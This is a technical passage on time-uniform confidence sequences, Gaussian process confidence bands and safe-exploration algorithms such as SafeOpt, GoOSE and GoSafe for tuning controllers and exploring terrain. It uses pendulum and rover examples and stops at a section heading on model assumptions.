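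$$1\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\text{stopped fortune after } T \text{ rounds}]\ \ge\ \frac1\delta\Pr(A_T)$$

Hence Pr(A_T) is at most δ for every T. The events A_T expand as T grows, and their union is the event of ever reaching 1/δ, so that event also has probability at most δ.

For a single round fixed in advance, Markov's inequality bounds the failure probability by δ. Ville's inequality gives the same bound on the probability of a failure in at least one round, whereas a union bound over T rounds would give Tδ.

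### A confidence sequence for one set of gains

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … that all contain the true value m with high probability:

$$\Pr\big(m\in C_t\ \text{for all } t\ge 1\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

According to *Confidence Horizons* (2026), the key difference between these bounds and ordinary intervals is that "for all t" is inside the probability. The idea goes back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that this definition is equivalent to validity at any random time. An engineer can therefore stop whenever the results look best, or continue past the planned end, and the interval still holds.

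Ville's inequality gives a simple way to build one. Let each measured margin be m plus an error εᵢ. Assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian with scale R given the past, which means that for every number λ the expected value of exp(λεᵢ), given all earlier results, is at most exp(λ²R²/2). Write S_t for the sum of the first t errors and define

$$M_t=\exp\!\Big(\lambda S_t-\frac{\lambda^2R^2t}{2}\Big)$$

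Each new error multiplies M_t by exp(λε − λ²R²/2), whose expected value is at most 1 by assumption. M_t is therefore a supermartingale that starts at 1 and is never negative. By Ville's inequality it stays below 1/δ forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by λt, for a positive λ, gives

$$\frac{S_t}{t}<\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda t}+\frac{\lambda R^2}{2}\quad\text{for all } t$$

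The left side is the amount by which the average reading exceeds the true margin, so subtracting the right side from the average gives a lower bound on the margin that holds at every t.

The engineer must choose λ before seeing data. Choosing λ to make the bound tightest after 20 rollouts gives a width of R√(2 ln(1/δ)/20) at t = 20, the same as Hoeffding's width for a number of rollouts fixed in advance. Requiring the bound to hold at all other times therefore does not widen it at t = 20. It does make the bound wider than Hoeffding's at other times, by 25 per cent after 80 rollouts and by a factor of five after 2,000. The width never falls below λR²/2, however much data the engineer collects.

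Statisticians remove this defect by averaging over many values of λ, a technique called the method of mixtures. An average of supermartingales is again a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality still applies. If the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(ρR²), the average has a closed form, and the resulting two-sided bound is

$$|S_t|<R\sqrt{(t+\rho)\,\ln\frac{t+\rho}{\rho\,\delta^2}}\quad\text{for all } t$$

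Dividing by t gives an interval for m whose width shrinks to zero as t grows. To make the interval as narrow as possible at a given sample size, ρ should be about one eighth of that sample size when δ = 0.05.

The next table compares the half-widths of two-sided intervals at δ = 0.05. The units are multiples of R/√t, which is the standard error when R is the standard deviation of the noise. The union bound uses the quadratic schedule.

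| Interval | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid at one planned t only | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Union bound over all t | 4.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Normal mixture, tuned for t = 100 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Log-log bound of Howard and colleagues | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

After 1,000 readings the union bound is nearly twice as wide as the mixture bound, and it would need more than three times as many readings to become as narrow. The mixture bound's advantage is smaller in a short run of known length. An engineer who plans exactly 20 readings and splits δ equally among them gets a multiple of 3.7 at every check. A mixture tuned for 20 readings gives 4.7 after the first reading, 3.3 after the fifth and 3.0 after the twentieth.

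The log-log bound in the last row uses a union bound over epochs of time rather than over individual readings. Howard and colleagues make each epoch twice as long as the one before, give each a share of δ, and apply the straight-line bound from Ville's inequality within each one. Only about log₂ t epochs have begun by reading t, so the shares shrink slowly and the multiple grows at the rate of √(ln ln t). By the law of the iterated logarithm, no confidence sequence can have a slower rate. Howard and colleagues still recommend mixtures for most practical work, because an experiment's longest feasible duration is rarely more than a hundred times its shortest, and over such a range a well-tuned mixture is narrower.

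They also prove that tightening a normal mixture bound at every t raises the chance of an error. Their methods can keep the interval within twice the width of the textbook interval of ±1.96 standard errors over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

The engineer must know R, a limit on the noise, in advance. Replacing R in the mixture formula with the spread of the observed readings invalidates the guarantee. For readings confined to a known range, Howard and colleagues give a valid bound that measures the spread by summing the squared differences between each reading and a prediction made before that reading arrived. With enough data, the interval reflects the actual noise, even if the possible range is much larger.

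### The Gaussian process band

With 20 experiments, an engineer tuning a controller will try any one set of gains at most once or twice, and needs bounds on gains that nobody has tried. A confidence sequence for one set of gains doesn't provide those bounds. Gaussian process regression gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every candidate at once.

The method starts with a kernel k(θ, θ′), which measures how similar two sets of gains are. It equals 1 for identical gains, and for common kernels it falls towards 0 as they move apart. After t experiments the method has a vector y of measured margins, a matrix K of similarities between the tested gains, and a vector k(θ) of similarities between a candidate θ and each tested set. The estimate and its variance are

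$$\mu_t(\theta)=k(\theta)^{\top}(K+\kappa I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma_t^2(\theta)=1-k(\theta)^{\top}(K+\kappa I)^{-1}k(\theta)$$

Here κ is a positive number that controls how much weight the method gives a single reading. With κ = 1 and one reading y, the estimate at the tested gains is y/2 and the standard deviation there is 0.71. At gains with similarity 0.6 to the tested ones, the estimate is 0.3y and the standard deviation is 0.91. The estimate is closer to zero than the reading, so it would be biased even without noise.

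Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove a bound on the error of this estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\mu_{t-1}(\theta)-g(\theta)|\le\beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(\theta),\qquad \beta_t=B+R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}$$

for all gains θ and all iterations t at once, where g is the true safety margin. They set κ = 1 + 2/T for a run of T iterations. The theorem treats g as one fixed, unknown function, so the Gaussian process is only a tool for computing the estimate. Safe-learning algorithms use the lower edge of this band to decide which gains they may try next.

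B is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of g, which measures how complex g is relative to the kernel. B therefore limits both how large g can be and how fast it can change. For example, with B = 1 and the squared exponential kernel k = exp(−s²/(2l²)), where s is the distance between two gains, |g(θ)| is at most 1 everywhere and g can change by at most 0.89 between gains one length l apart.

R is the sub-Gaussian scale of the noise, as before. Noise that always stays between −R and R meets the sub-Gaussian condition, and so does normal noise with standard deviation R. The condition applies to each error given everything that came before it, including the choice of gains, so the theorem covers adaptive experiments.

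The information gain γ_t is the most that any t experiments could reveal about the function, in the sense of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the Gaussian process model it is the largest possible value of

$$\tfrac12\ln\det\!\big(I+K/\kappa\big)$$

over all choices of t sets of gains. Repeating one set 20 times with κ = 1 gives ½ ln 21, or 1.5. Twenty sets with no similarity to one another would give 20 × ½ ln 2, or 6.9. A smooth kernel makes most gains informative about their neighbours, so later experiments add little. For the squared exponential kernel with d gains, γ_T grows no faster than (ln T)^(d+1). For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, the known limit is a power of T.

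### How the proof works

The error μ − g has two parts. The first is the bias from pulling the estimate towards zero. Chowdhury and Gopalan show that it is at most Bσ(θ), because a function of small norm cannot differ much from its smoothed version. The second comes from the noise in the readings, and they bound it by σ(θ) times N_t, which measures the total effect of the noise and does not depend on θ. One bound on N_t therefore covers every candidate, so the proof doesn't need a union bound over them.

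To bound N_t at every iteration, they use a mixture as before. Take R = 1, fix any function h, and consider

$$M_t^h=\exp\!\Big(\sum_{s\le t}\varepsilon_s h(\theta_s)-\tfrac12\sum_{s\le t}h(\theta_s)^2\Big)$$

This is a nonnegative supermartingale for the same reason as the exponential of S_t. Now h(θ_s) plays the role of λ, and it may vary from one experiment to the next because the procedure chooses θ_s before the noise ε_s occurs. Averaging over functions h drawn at random from a Gaussian process gives

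$$M_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det(I+K)}}\exp\!\big(\tfrac12N_t^2\big)$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, at every iteration M_t stays below 1/δ and N_t is therefore at most √(2 ln(√det(I + K)/δ)). Restoring the noise scale multiplies this bound by R. Since ½ ln det(I + K) is at most γ_t, replacing it with γ_t gives the square-root term in β_t, except for an extra 1. That 1 comes from setting κ slightly above 1, which covers the case where K has no inverse.

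If the engineer tests only one set of gains, every entry of K is 1 and det(I + K) is t + 1. The noise bound is then the normal mixture bound with ρ = 1, so the band extends the confidence sequence from one set of gains to a whole function.

Srinivas and colleagues proved a band of this kind in 2009 for noise whose magnitude has a known limit. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved the mixture bound in 2011 for functions that are linear in a finite number of features. Their bound grows with the number of features, so the argument fails for kernels with infinitely many. Chowdhury and Gopalan solved this by mixing over random functions and random number sequences at the same time. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) also extends the 2011 result to kernels and describes the 2009 band for functions of bounded norm as quite loose.

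### A worked example

Suppose B = 1, R = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05. Then ln(1/δ) is 3.0, the square root is √(2 × 14.0) = 5.29, and β is 1 + 0.529 = 1.53. The table changes one quantity at a time.

| Change | β | Change in the width of the band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.53 | |
| δ cut from 0.05 to 0.0005 | 1.61 | 5 per cent wider |
| γ doubled to 20 | 1.69 | 11 per cent wider |
| R doubled to 0.2 | 2.06 | 35 per cent wider |
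| B doubled to 2 | 2.53 | 65 per cent wider |

Cutting δ a hundredfold barely widens the bound, because δ enters through a logarithm inside a square root, which is multiplied by a small R. B is added to the width directly. A small δ protects only against unlucky noise. If the true norm exceeds B, or the noise is heavier than R allows, the theorem does not apply, however small δ is. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2026) point out that one large enough sensor error can move the estimate arbitrarily far from the true function.

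The multiplier in the 2009 theorem is √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)), which is about 890 at iteration 30 for the same B, γ and δ. The two theorems use different values of κ, which affects σ, but even after the largest possible correction for that difference, the older band is more than 50 times as wide. A band that wide would certify almost nothing, which helps explain why practitioners replace the multiplier with a constant.

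The value 1.53, which seems to justify the multiple of 2 that many practitioners use, depends on κ being close to 1. Most tuning software instead sets κ to the variance of the noise, here R² = 0.01. Rescaling the theorem for that choice gives a multiplier of B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))), which is 6.3 if γ is still 10. The band is not necessarily wider, because σ is smaller. Suppose the engineer repeats one set of gains 20 times and uses the determinant itself in place of γ. With κ = 1, the multiplier is 1.3 and the band extends 0.28 either side of the estimate. With κ = 0.01, the band extends only 0.10, but the multiplier is 4.7, so a multiplier of 2 would be too small to satisfy the theorem.

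Computing the determinant for the gains actually tested also avoids needing to know γ, which is a worst case over all possible experiments. Chowdhury and Gopalan first prove their noise bound with the determinant, then replace it with γ. The determinant form is never looser, and a cautious procedure that stays near its safe seed may have gained much less information than the worst case.

### Tighter bounds since 2021

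Researchers usually measure a tuning algorithm by its regret, the total shortfall of the gains it tried compared with the best gains. Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound on the regret grows like √T·γ_T. For a Matérn kernel of smoothness 2.5 and two gains, the growth rate of γ_T that they quote makes this bound grow faster than T, so it doesn't guarantee that the average shortfall shrinks. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) improves the analysis of the same algorithm by matching κ to the smoothness of the kernel and combining this with an existing bound on the noise. This guarantees that the average shortfall shrinks to zero for such kernels.

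*Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) gives a Bernstein-type bound, which uses the noise variance where the standard formula has only the scale R. This helps when the noise is usually small but occasionally large, or when it is stronger at some gains than at others. The bound also does not grow with the number of features, which is essential for kernels with infinitely many.

No exact bound is available for some other problems, such as estimating a treatment effect from observational data. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) offers approximate confidence sequences for these problems, with widths that adapt to the variance. The approximation becomes accurate only as data accumulate, so these sequences give no firm guarantee to an engineer with 20 experiments.

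In *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, Wang, Wang and Wei (2026) tighten the older band of Srinivas and colleagues that assumes the unknown function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. They use the band to decide when to stop tuning, so it must hold at every iteration, and they still divide δ over iterations by the quadratic schedule. They drop the union bound over the other candidates for the interval at the chosen gains, because the algorithm's next choice is fixed once the history is known. They also use exact normal probabilities instead of the earlier proof's simpler upper limit, and one-sided intervals where only one side matters. For 1,000 candidates, a δ of 0.05 and iteration 100, these changes reduce the multiplier at the chosen gains from 6.3 to about 4.5 standard deviations.

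The reduction depends on the random-draw assumption. If the function is a draw from the Gaussian process and the noise is normal, then its value at any gains, given the data, follows exactly the normal distribution the method computes, however the algorithm chose its experiments. The probability 1 − δ then averages over all the functions the process could have produced. For one particular pendulum whose margin is an unusual function under that model, the chance of a false bound may be much higher than δ. By contrast, Chowdhury and Gopalan's band holds with probability 1 − δ for each function whose norm is at most B.

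## The induction that keeps exploration safe

A confidence band bounds the safety margin of every candidate gain. A safe-exploration algorithm uses the band to choose experiments, testing only gains that the band shows to be safe, and a proof by induction establishes that this rule keeps the whole run safe. Most later methods build on the SafeOpt rule, given in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015).

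### SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt searches a finite list of candidates for the best one and requires every candidate it tries to have a true value of at least a threshold h. In the original version, a single function is both the score and the safety margin. Suppose an engineer tunes one pendulum gain x on a grid with steps of 0.1, where the safety margin is g(x) and h is zero.

The procedure starts from a safe seed, here the single gain x = 0. Because the engineer vouches for the seed, SafeOpt sets the seed's lower bound to the threshold before collecting any data. All other gains start with no bounds. Each iteration has four steps.

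1. **Update the band.** SafeOpt computes the Gaussian process interval for each gain and intersects it with all earlier intervals for the same gain. This gives a lower bound l_t(x) that never falls and an upper bound u_t(x) that never rises.
2. **Expand the safe set.** The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change, so two gains a distance d apart differ in margin by at most Ld. A gain x′ joins the safe set S_t if some gain x already in the set satisfies l_t(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h.
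3. **List the gains worth testing.** These are the safe gains that might be the best one, and the safe gains that might enlarge the set. A gain might enlarge the set if its upper bound, taken as the true margin, would certify a gain outside.
4. **Test the gain on that list with the widest interval.** Its interval has the most to lose, and the new reading goes into the band at the next iteration.

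The table follows four experiments with L = 2.

| Experiment | Gain tested | Lower bound there | Certified gains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 to 0.5 |

A lower bound of 0.6 certifies every gain within 0.3, because 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. After the first experiment, the widest intervals are at the edges of the certified range, so the next two experiments go there. The fourth experiment certifies nothing new, because a lower bound of 0.1 certifies only gains within 0.05, which is half a grid step. Repeating the measurement at x = 0.5 might raise the lower bound to 0.2, which is enough to certify the next grid point. If the true margin at 0.5 is below 0.2, no number of measurements there will certify that point.

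SafeOpt deliberately tests candidates near the edge of the certified set. Sui and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that always tests the certified candidate with the highest upper bound. The simpler rule was about as safe, but it sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it neglected candidates barely above the threshold that would have let it certify more. On 100 random functions drawn from the assumed Gaussian process, with 100 different seeds each, both rules were very unlikely to test a value below the threshold. On a set of film ratings, where a recommendation counted as unsafe if the viewer rated the film below the average, SafeOpt still occasionally made an unsafe recommendation. The theorem does not strictly cover that case, because the model of viewers' tastes was fitted to data and only approximate.

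SafeOpt's theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, both that every tested candidate is safe and that after t* iterations the algorithm has found a candidate within ε of the best one it could safely reach, where ε is in the units of the margin. The safety claim applies from the first experiment, but the claim about finding the optimum applies only after far more experiments than anyone will run. With 100 reachable candidates, noise of scale 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula for t* gives about 20 trillion experiments, even if the information gain stays at 10. Most of that number comes from the very wide 2009 band that the theorem uses.

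### The proof

The proof of Murali and colleagues' theorem for their rover takes only a few lines. Their algorithm certifies the cells of a map by the same expansion rule as SafeOpt, but it estimates the margin at a cell by averaging nearby readings instead of fitting a Gaussian process. Let X_t be the set of states certified at time t. The good event is that the true margin g(s) lies inside its interval at every state s and every time t.

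**Base case.** X₀ is the seed, and the theorem assumes that every state in it is safe.

**Inductive step.** Suppose every state in X_{t−1} is safe, and let s be a state that joins at time t. By the expansion rule, some state s′ in X_{t−1}, at a distance r from s, satisfies l_t(s′) − Lr ≥ h. On the good event the true margin at s′ lies in every interval computed so far, hence in their intersection, so g(s′) ≥ l_t(s′). The margin at s can be lower than the margin at s′ by at most Lr. Together,

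$$h\le l_t(s')-Lr\le g(s')-Lr\le g(s)$$

so s is safe.

On the good event, X_t contains only safe states for every t. The rover moves only within X_t, so it never enters an unsafe state. The good event has probability at least 1 − δ, so the probability of a run without violations is also at least 1 − δ.

If the good event holds, each certificate follows by arithmetic, so δ counts only once and the chance of any violation is at most δ, however long the run lasts.

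Murali and colleagues apply the union bound across states. The rover estimates two functions, a reward and a safety margin, at each state, which makes 800 estimates on a map of 20 by 20 cells. Each estimate is allowed a failure probability of δ/800, or 0.0000625 when δ is 0.05. A supermartingale argument like the one behind confidence sequences makes each estimate's bound valid at all times at once, so δ doesn't have to be divided further over time.

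Time still affects the width of the intervals. With the settings Murali and colleagues used on this map, the interval extends 0.33 either side of the estimate after one reading near a cell, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never shrinks below 0.08 either side, because the average includes readings from neighbouring cells, whose margins may differ.

The chain of inequalities certifies s from a correct lower bound at s′ and a correct L, without using the safety of s′. The inductive hypothesis is necessary for the states already in the set. It also allows the rover to collect its data, because the rover can take readings only where it has been.

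### What happens when the constant is too small

Suppose the pendulum's margin can change by up to 3 per unit of gain, but the engineer has set L = 2. If the margin at x = 0 is exactly 0.6 and falls at the full rate, it reaches zero at x = 0.2 and −0.3 at x = 0.3. The certificate still covers every gain up to 0.3, so a third of the certified range on that side is unsafe. The rule for choosing experiments favours wide intervals, which tend to lie far from the data, so it places the second experiment at x = 0.3, the worst gain in the certified range.

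That experiment will probably reveal the violation, but SafeOpt as written does not withdraw the certificate. The lower bound at x = 0 is still 0.6, so x = 0.3 remains in the safe set. An engineer can add a check that stops the run if the upper bound of a certified gain falls below the threshold, since this can happen only if the band or L is wrong. The check can help prevent a second violation, though it comes too late for the first.

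If the band is correct, one mistaken certificate does not lead to others, because an unsafe gain has a lower bound below the threshold and the expansion rule can certify nothing from it. The mistake spreads when the band is also wrong at untested gains. This is likely, because the band there relies on the same assumption about how smoothly the margin varies. Suppose the lower bound at x = 0.3 is 0.2, but the true margin is −0.3. The algorithm then certifies x = 0.4, where the margin is −0.6 if it keeps falling at the same rate. If the lower bound at x = 0.4 is also falsely above the threshold, the algorithm can certify gains further out.

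In Murali and colleagues' algorithm, a single wrong number can cause both errors, because L determines the distance of each expansion and part of the width of the band. The speed of expansion matters too. GoOSE, the algorithm in Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause's *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), repeats the expansion until the set stops growing before it takes another reading. If each of m candidates in a row certifies the next, GoOSE certifies the whole row in one iteration, where an earlier method needed m − 1. This saves a lot of time when the assumptions hold, but when they don't, a false bound can spread along the whole row without any measurement that might expose it.

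Because L is hard to estimate, many experiments leave it out. Sui and colleagues note that SafeOpt can instead certify a candidate when its own lower bound is above the threshold, and Turchetta and colleagues did this in all their GoOSE experiments. The engineer no longer has to guess L, but safety then depends entirely on the kernel and the bound B on the function's norm, which are no easier to check.

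Keeping every interval inside the earlier ones has a similar drawback. The proofs about reaching the optimum need this nesting because it guarantees that the safe set never shrinks. But if one unlucky reading puts a lower bound too high at iteration 7, that bound stays in force for the rest of the run, even if a hundred later readings contradict it. An engineer may be able to detect the error by checking for empty intersections, since two intervals for the same gain that do not overlap cannot both contain the true margin. This check does not increase δ.

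### When the system cannot be reset

An engineer can set a pendulum upright again after each experiment, but nobody can lift a rover out of a crater on Mars. A state that is itself safe can still be a trap if every move from it leads to a dangerous one.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to this situation. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes a finite set of states and known moves without randomness, so that only the safety of each state is uncertain. It adds a state to the set the rover may visit only if three conditions hold:

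- the expansion rule certifies that the state is safe;
- the rover can get there in one move from the set it could already visit;
- a path leads back from the state to that earlier set, through certified states only.

For example, suppose the rover can roll down from its starting area onto a ledge, and the only way off is across a slope it has not yet certified. Even though the ledge is flat, SafeMDP keeps the rover off it until readings taken elsewhere are enough to certify the slope and the rest of a route home.

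The induction now proves that every state the rover may visit is safe and also has a safe route back to the seed. The second property follows in the same way as the first. A new state has a safe path to the earlier set, each state in the earlier set has a safe path to the seed by hypothesis, and the rover can join the two paths. Because the moves are known exactly, the return route adds no new failure probability, and the total is still at most δ. The seed must also meet this standard, so any two states in it must be connected by a path inside it. A single state where the rover can stand still is enough.

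SafeMDP tries to learn the whole safe region, even when the rover only needs to reach one place. GoOSE avoids this by keeping two sets. The pessimistic set contains the states that are safe even if every margin is at its lower bound, and the rover moves only there. The optimistic set contains the states that could still be safe. A planner that ignores safety proposes a target from the optimistic set, and GoOSE takes readings only where they help decide whether that target is safe.

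In simulations with terrain data from 16 sites on Mars, GoOSE found a first safe path with 30 per cent of the readings that SafeMDP needed. GoOSE's safety theorem uses the narrower band of Chowdhury and Gopalan. With the figures from the SafeOpt example, its formula for full exploration time gives about 1.1 million readings, which is far fewer than 20 trillion but still too many to be practical. The experiments used a fixed band multiplier of 3, which Turchetta and colleagues describe as safe in practice. They also fitted the model to 1,000 readings from each site beforehand and set the slope limit at 25 degrees for a rover that can climb 30, which gave the simulated rover more protection than the theorem describes.

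Murali and colleagues also tested their algorithm on a map of Martian terrain where about one cell in six was unsafe. It had no violations and completed its exploration phase in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, which entered an unsafe state once. The comparison is weak evidence about the earlier method's theorem, because Murali and colleagues chose that method's settings to reproduce published results.

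### Unknown dynamics and a region of return

A pendulum or a car has infinitely many states, and the engineer doesn't know exactly how it will move. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) replaces the list of return routes with a region of attraction, a set of states from which the current controller always brings the system back to its goal without letting it leave the set.

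The method finds such a region with a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. The energy of a mechanical system is often a good choice. If the controller lowers v at every time step from every state where v is at most c, the system never leaves that set of states and eventually settles at the goal. The only unknown is the part of the motion that a simple physical model gets wrong, which a Gaussian process estimates. Its confidence band holds at all iterations at once and gives an upper limit on v after the next time step.

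The check has to cover infinitely many states, so the algorithm tests a grid and requires a larger decrease there to account for the states in between. If no state is farther than 0.01 from a grid point and all the relevant Lipschitz constants equal 1, v must fall by more than 0.03 at each grid point. Close to the goal, v is smaller than 0.03 and cannot fall that far, so the engineer has to treat a small neighbourhood of the goal separately. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits the method to systems with few of them.

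Exploration starts with a controller that works in some small neighbourhood of the goal. The system may try any action for which the upper limit on the next value of v is at most c, so it lands inside the region of attraction and the current controller can take over. Each iteration uses the new data to improve the controller and enlarge the region. If the improvement fails and the region shrinks, the engineer can return to the previous controller, because its certificate is still valid. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, every estimated region lies inside the true one and no experiment takes the system outside the true region.

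Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from large angles. Their initial physical model had too small a mass and no friction, so the first controller worked only near the vertical. After 50 data points, a neural network controller had a much larger region of attraction, and the pendulum never fell. They set the band multiplier to 2, which they acknowledge gives a high-probability guarantee for each state separately but not for all states together. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work but does not test the joint guarantee.

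As and colleagues object that the theory assumes access to a simulator that can produce a reading from any chosen state and action. Berkenkamp and colleagues partly concede this. Their rule for choosing experiments assumes that the system can reach every state in the region, and they note that unreachable states limit any practical scheme. The objection is more about how quickly the algorithm learns than whether it is safe, because the condition on v applies to any action the system takes.

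### Safe sets of whole policies

A walking robot may have thousands of adjustable parameters, far too many to cover with a grid. SafeOpt can treat each policy as one candidate, but As and colleagues point out that this works only for policies with a few parameters. Their algorithm, ActSafe, learns a model of the robot's motion and applies the induction to policies through that model.

The safe seed is a set of policies whose expected total cost per episode is at most a limit d. (An episode is a rollout of fixed length.) After each episode the algorithm keeps every model of the dynamics that is consistent with the data so far. It calculates the expected cost of each trusted policy under the worst of these models, which gives a pessimistic cost P(π′). A new policy π joins the safe set if some trusted policy π′ satisfies

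$$P(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d$$

This is the expansion rule of SafeOpt with policies in place of gains. The distance D limits how much the expected cost can rise if the robot switches from π′ to π. It has one term for the direct effect of different actions on the cost and another for the different states those actions lead to.

The second term makes D very large. Consider an episode of 100 time steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, random disturbances of scale 0.1, and Lipschitz constants of 1 for both the cost and the motion. Two policies whose actions differ by 0.001 at every step are then about 100 apart, which is the highest total cost an episode can have. With a cost limit of 10, a trusted policy with a pessimistic cost of 5 can be used to certify only policies whose actions stay within about 0.00005 of its own. The distance grows roughly with the square of the episode's length. The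 rule is therefore sound, but it expands the set of trusted policies in very small steps and serves mainly to prove that safe learning is possible.

ActSafe then chooses the policy in the safe set whose predicted path passes through the states where the model is most uncertain, runs it for one episode and updates the model. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops exploring and looks for the policy with the highest reward. As and colleagues prove that a finite number of episodes is enough to find a nearly optimal policy, in addition to the joint guarantee on expected cost. They describe this as the first work to prove both results for learned models of systems with continuous states and actions. The proof assumes normally distributed disturbances, a bounded RKHS norm for the unknown dynamics and the safe seed.

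The version of ActSafe used on larger problems never lists the safe policies. It defines them implicitly through a learned model with uncertainty estimates, which lets it control simulated robots from camera images. In these tests it had significantly fewer constraint violations than other methods, though this does not mean it had none. The neural network models in this version have no proven confidence band, so the probability of the good event on which the induction depends is unknown.

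### Where the induction cannot start or cannot go

Without a seed, the induction has no base case, and nothing constrains the first action. Even a safe seed may not allow any exploration. If the margin at the seed is 0.05 and L is 2, the expansion rule reaches only gains within 0.025 of it. On a grid with steps of 0.1, the safe set then never grows, however many times the engineer repeats the experiment. An engineer should therefore prefer a seed with a large margin to one with a good score. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, the seed was a single controller that already worked.

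The expansion rule also cannot cross a gap. Suppose an unsafe gain z lies between a certified gain x and another gain x′. The margin is below the threshold at z, so at x it exceeds the threshold by less than L|x − z|. Since x′ is farther from x than z is, the lower bound at x can never certify x′. When several gains are tuned, the search can go around an unsafe patch but not through a complete barrier. SafeOpt can then find only the best gains on its own side, and the engineer cannot tell whether better ones exist beyond it. According to *GoSafe*, separate safe regions occur, for example, in the gains of some linear systems, and similar local optima appear when a two-legged robot learns to walk.

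GoSafe crosses such gaps by using the fact that a robot's failure takes time. SafeOpt treats an experiment as a single event whose outcome is fixed once the engineer has chosen the gains. On a pendulum, though, a sensor can follow the angle throughout the rollout, and a different controller can take over before the pole falls. The GoSafe algorithm therefore certifies pairs, each consisting of a set of gains and a starting state from which those gains are safe. It works in three stages:

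1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state, and so finds the best gains in the seed's own region.
2. It varies the starting state as well. This builds up a map of states from which at least one known set of gains can recover.
3. It tries gains with no certificate at all. If the state reaches the edge of the map, the algorithm switches to gains that are certified from that state.

If a trial in the third stage finishes without a switch, the algorithm adds the trial's gains to the safe set and returns to the first stage to explore the region around them. The order of the stages matters because a small map would force the algorithm to interrupt almost every trial in the third stage.

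In the first two stages, every experiment lies in the certified set, so SafeOpt's theorem guarantees safety. In the third, either the state never reaches the edge of the map, or the algorithm switches to a pair that the same theorem covers. These guarantees all hold on a single good event with probability at least 1 − δ. Finding the best gains overall also requires their trajectory to stay inside the states that the algorithm can learn to recover from, since otherwise it will interrupt that trial every time.

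On the real Furuta pendulum, the constraint kept both the pole and the arm within 90 degrees. Readings arrived 50 times a second, so the algorithm could not react at the exact edge of the map. It switched controllers when the lower bound on the smallest distance to the limits fell below 1 radian, about 57 degrees. The algorithm interrupted most trials in the third stage, but it eventually found a second region of safe gains, separate from the seed's region, where the best gains scored slightly higher.

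In two runs, a method that does not penalize failures found similar gains in 28 and 18 iterations, with 10 and 7 failures. GoSafe had no failures but needed many more experiments, including 100 for the second stage alone. The gain in score on this pendulum was small, so the extra experiments would be hard to justify unless the engineer had reason to think the seed was in a poor region.

The approach also requires that danger be detectable before harm occurs. In another test of SafeOpt, Sui and colleagues used recorded muscle responses of rats to electrical spinal stimulation, where a bad electrode setting is often painful. The harm may occur as soon as the current flows, and a backup controller cannot undo it. In such cases, the search stays within the region around its seed.

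## Assumptions about the model class and the noise

By induction, a run is safe if every confidence bound used in it is correct. The bounds depend on assumptions about the unknown margin and the measurement noise, and δ does not include the chance that those assumptions are false.

### Why data alone are not enough

Suppose an engineer has tested 20 sets of pendulum gains and found them all safe. From any margin function that fits the readings, we can subtract a spike at some untested gains, thin enough to miss all 20 tested sets. The new function fits equally well but is unsafe at those untested gains. More experiments don't help, because a thinner spike can miss any finite number of them. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) note in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that no algorithm can solve the problem without additional assumptions.

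A bound on the RKHS norm rules out spikes that are both thin and deep. The noise-free case shows how much depends on its value. Let s be the function with the smallest norm that passes through all the readings. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, use the standard error bound

$$|g(\theta)-s(\theta)|\le P(\theta)\sqrt{B^2-\|s\|^2}$$

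where g is the true margin, B is the assumed limit on its norm, and P(θ) is zero at the tested gains and rises towards 1 as the similarity to them falls. Suppose the only reading is 0.6 and the safety threshold is zero. At gains with similarity 0.9 to the tested ones, s is 0.54 and P is 0.44. If B is 1, the margin there is at least 0.19, so the gains are safe. If B is 2, the bound guarantees only −0.29, and some function with norm 2 passes through the reading and takes exactly that value. An engineer who assumes 1 when the truth is 2 may therefore certify unsafe gains, and the reading gives no warning.

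### What the usual guarantee assumes

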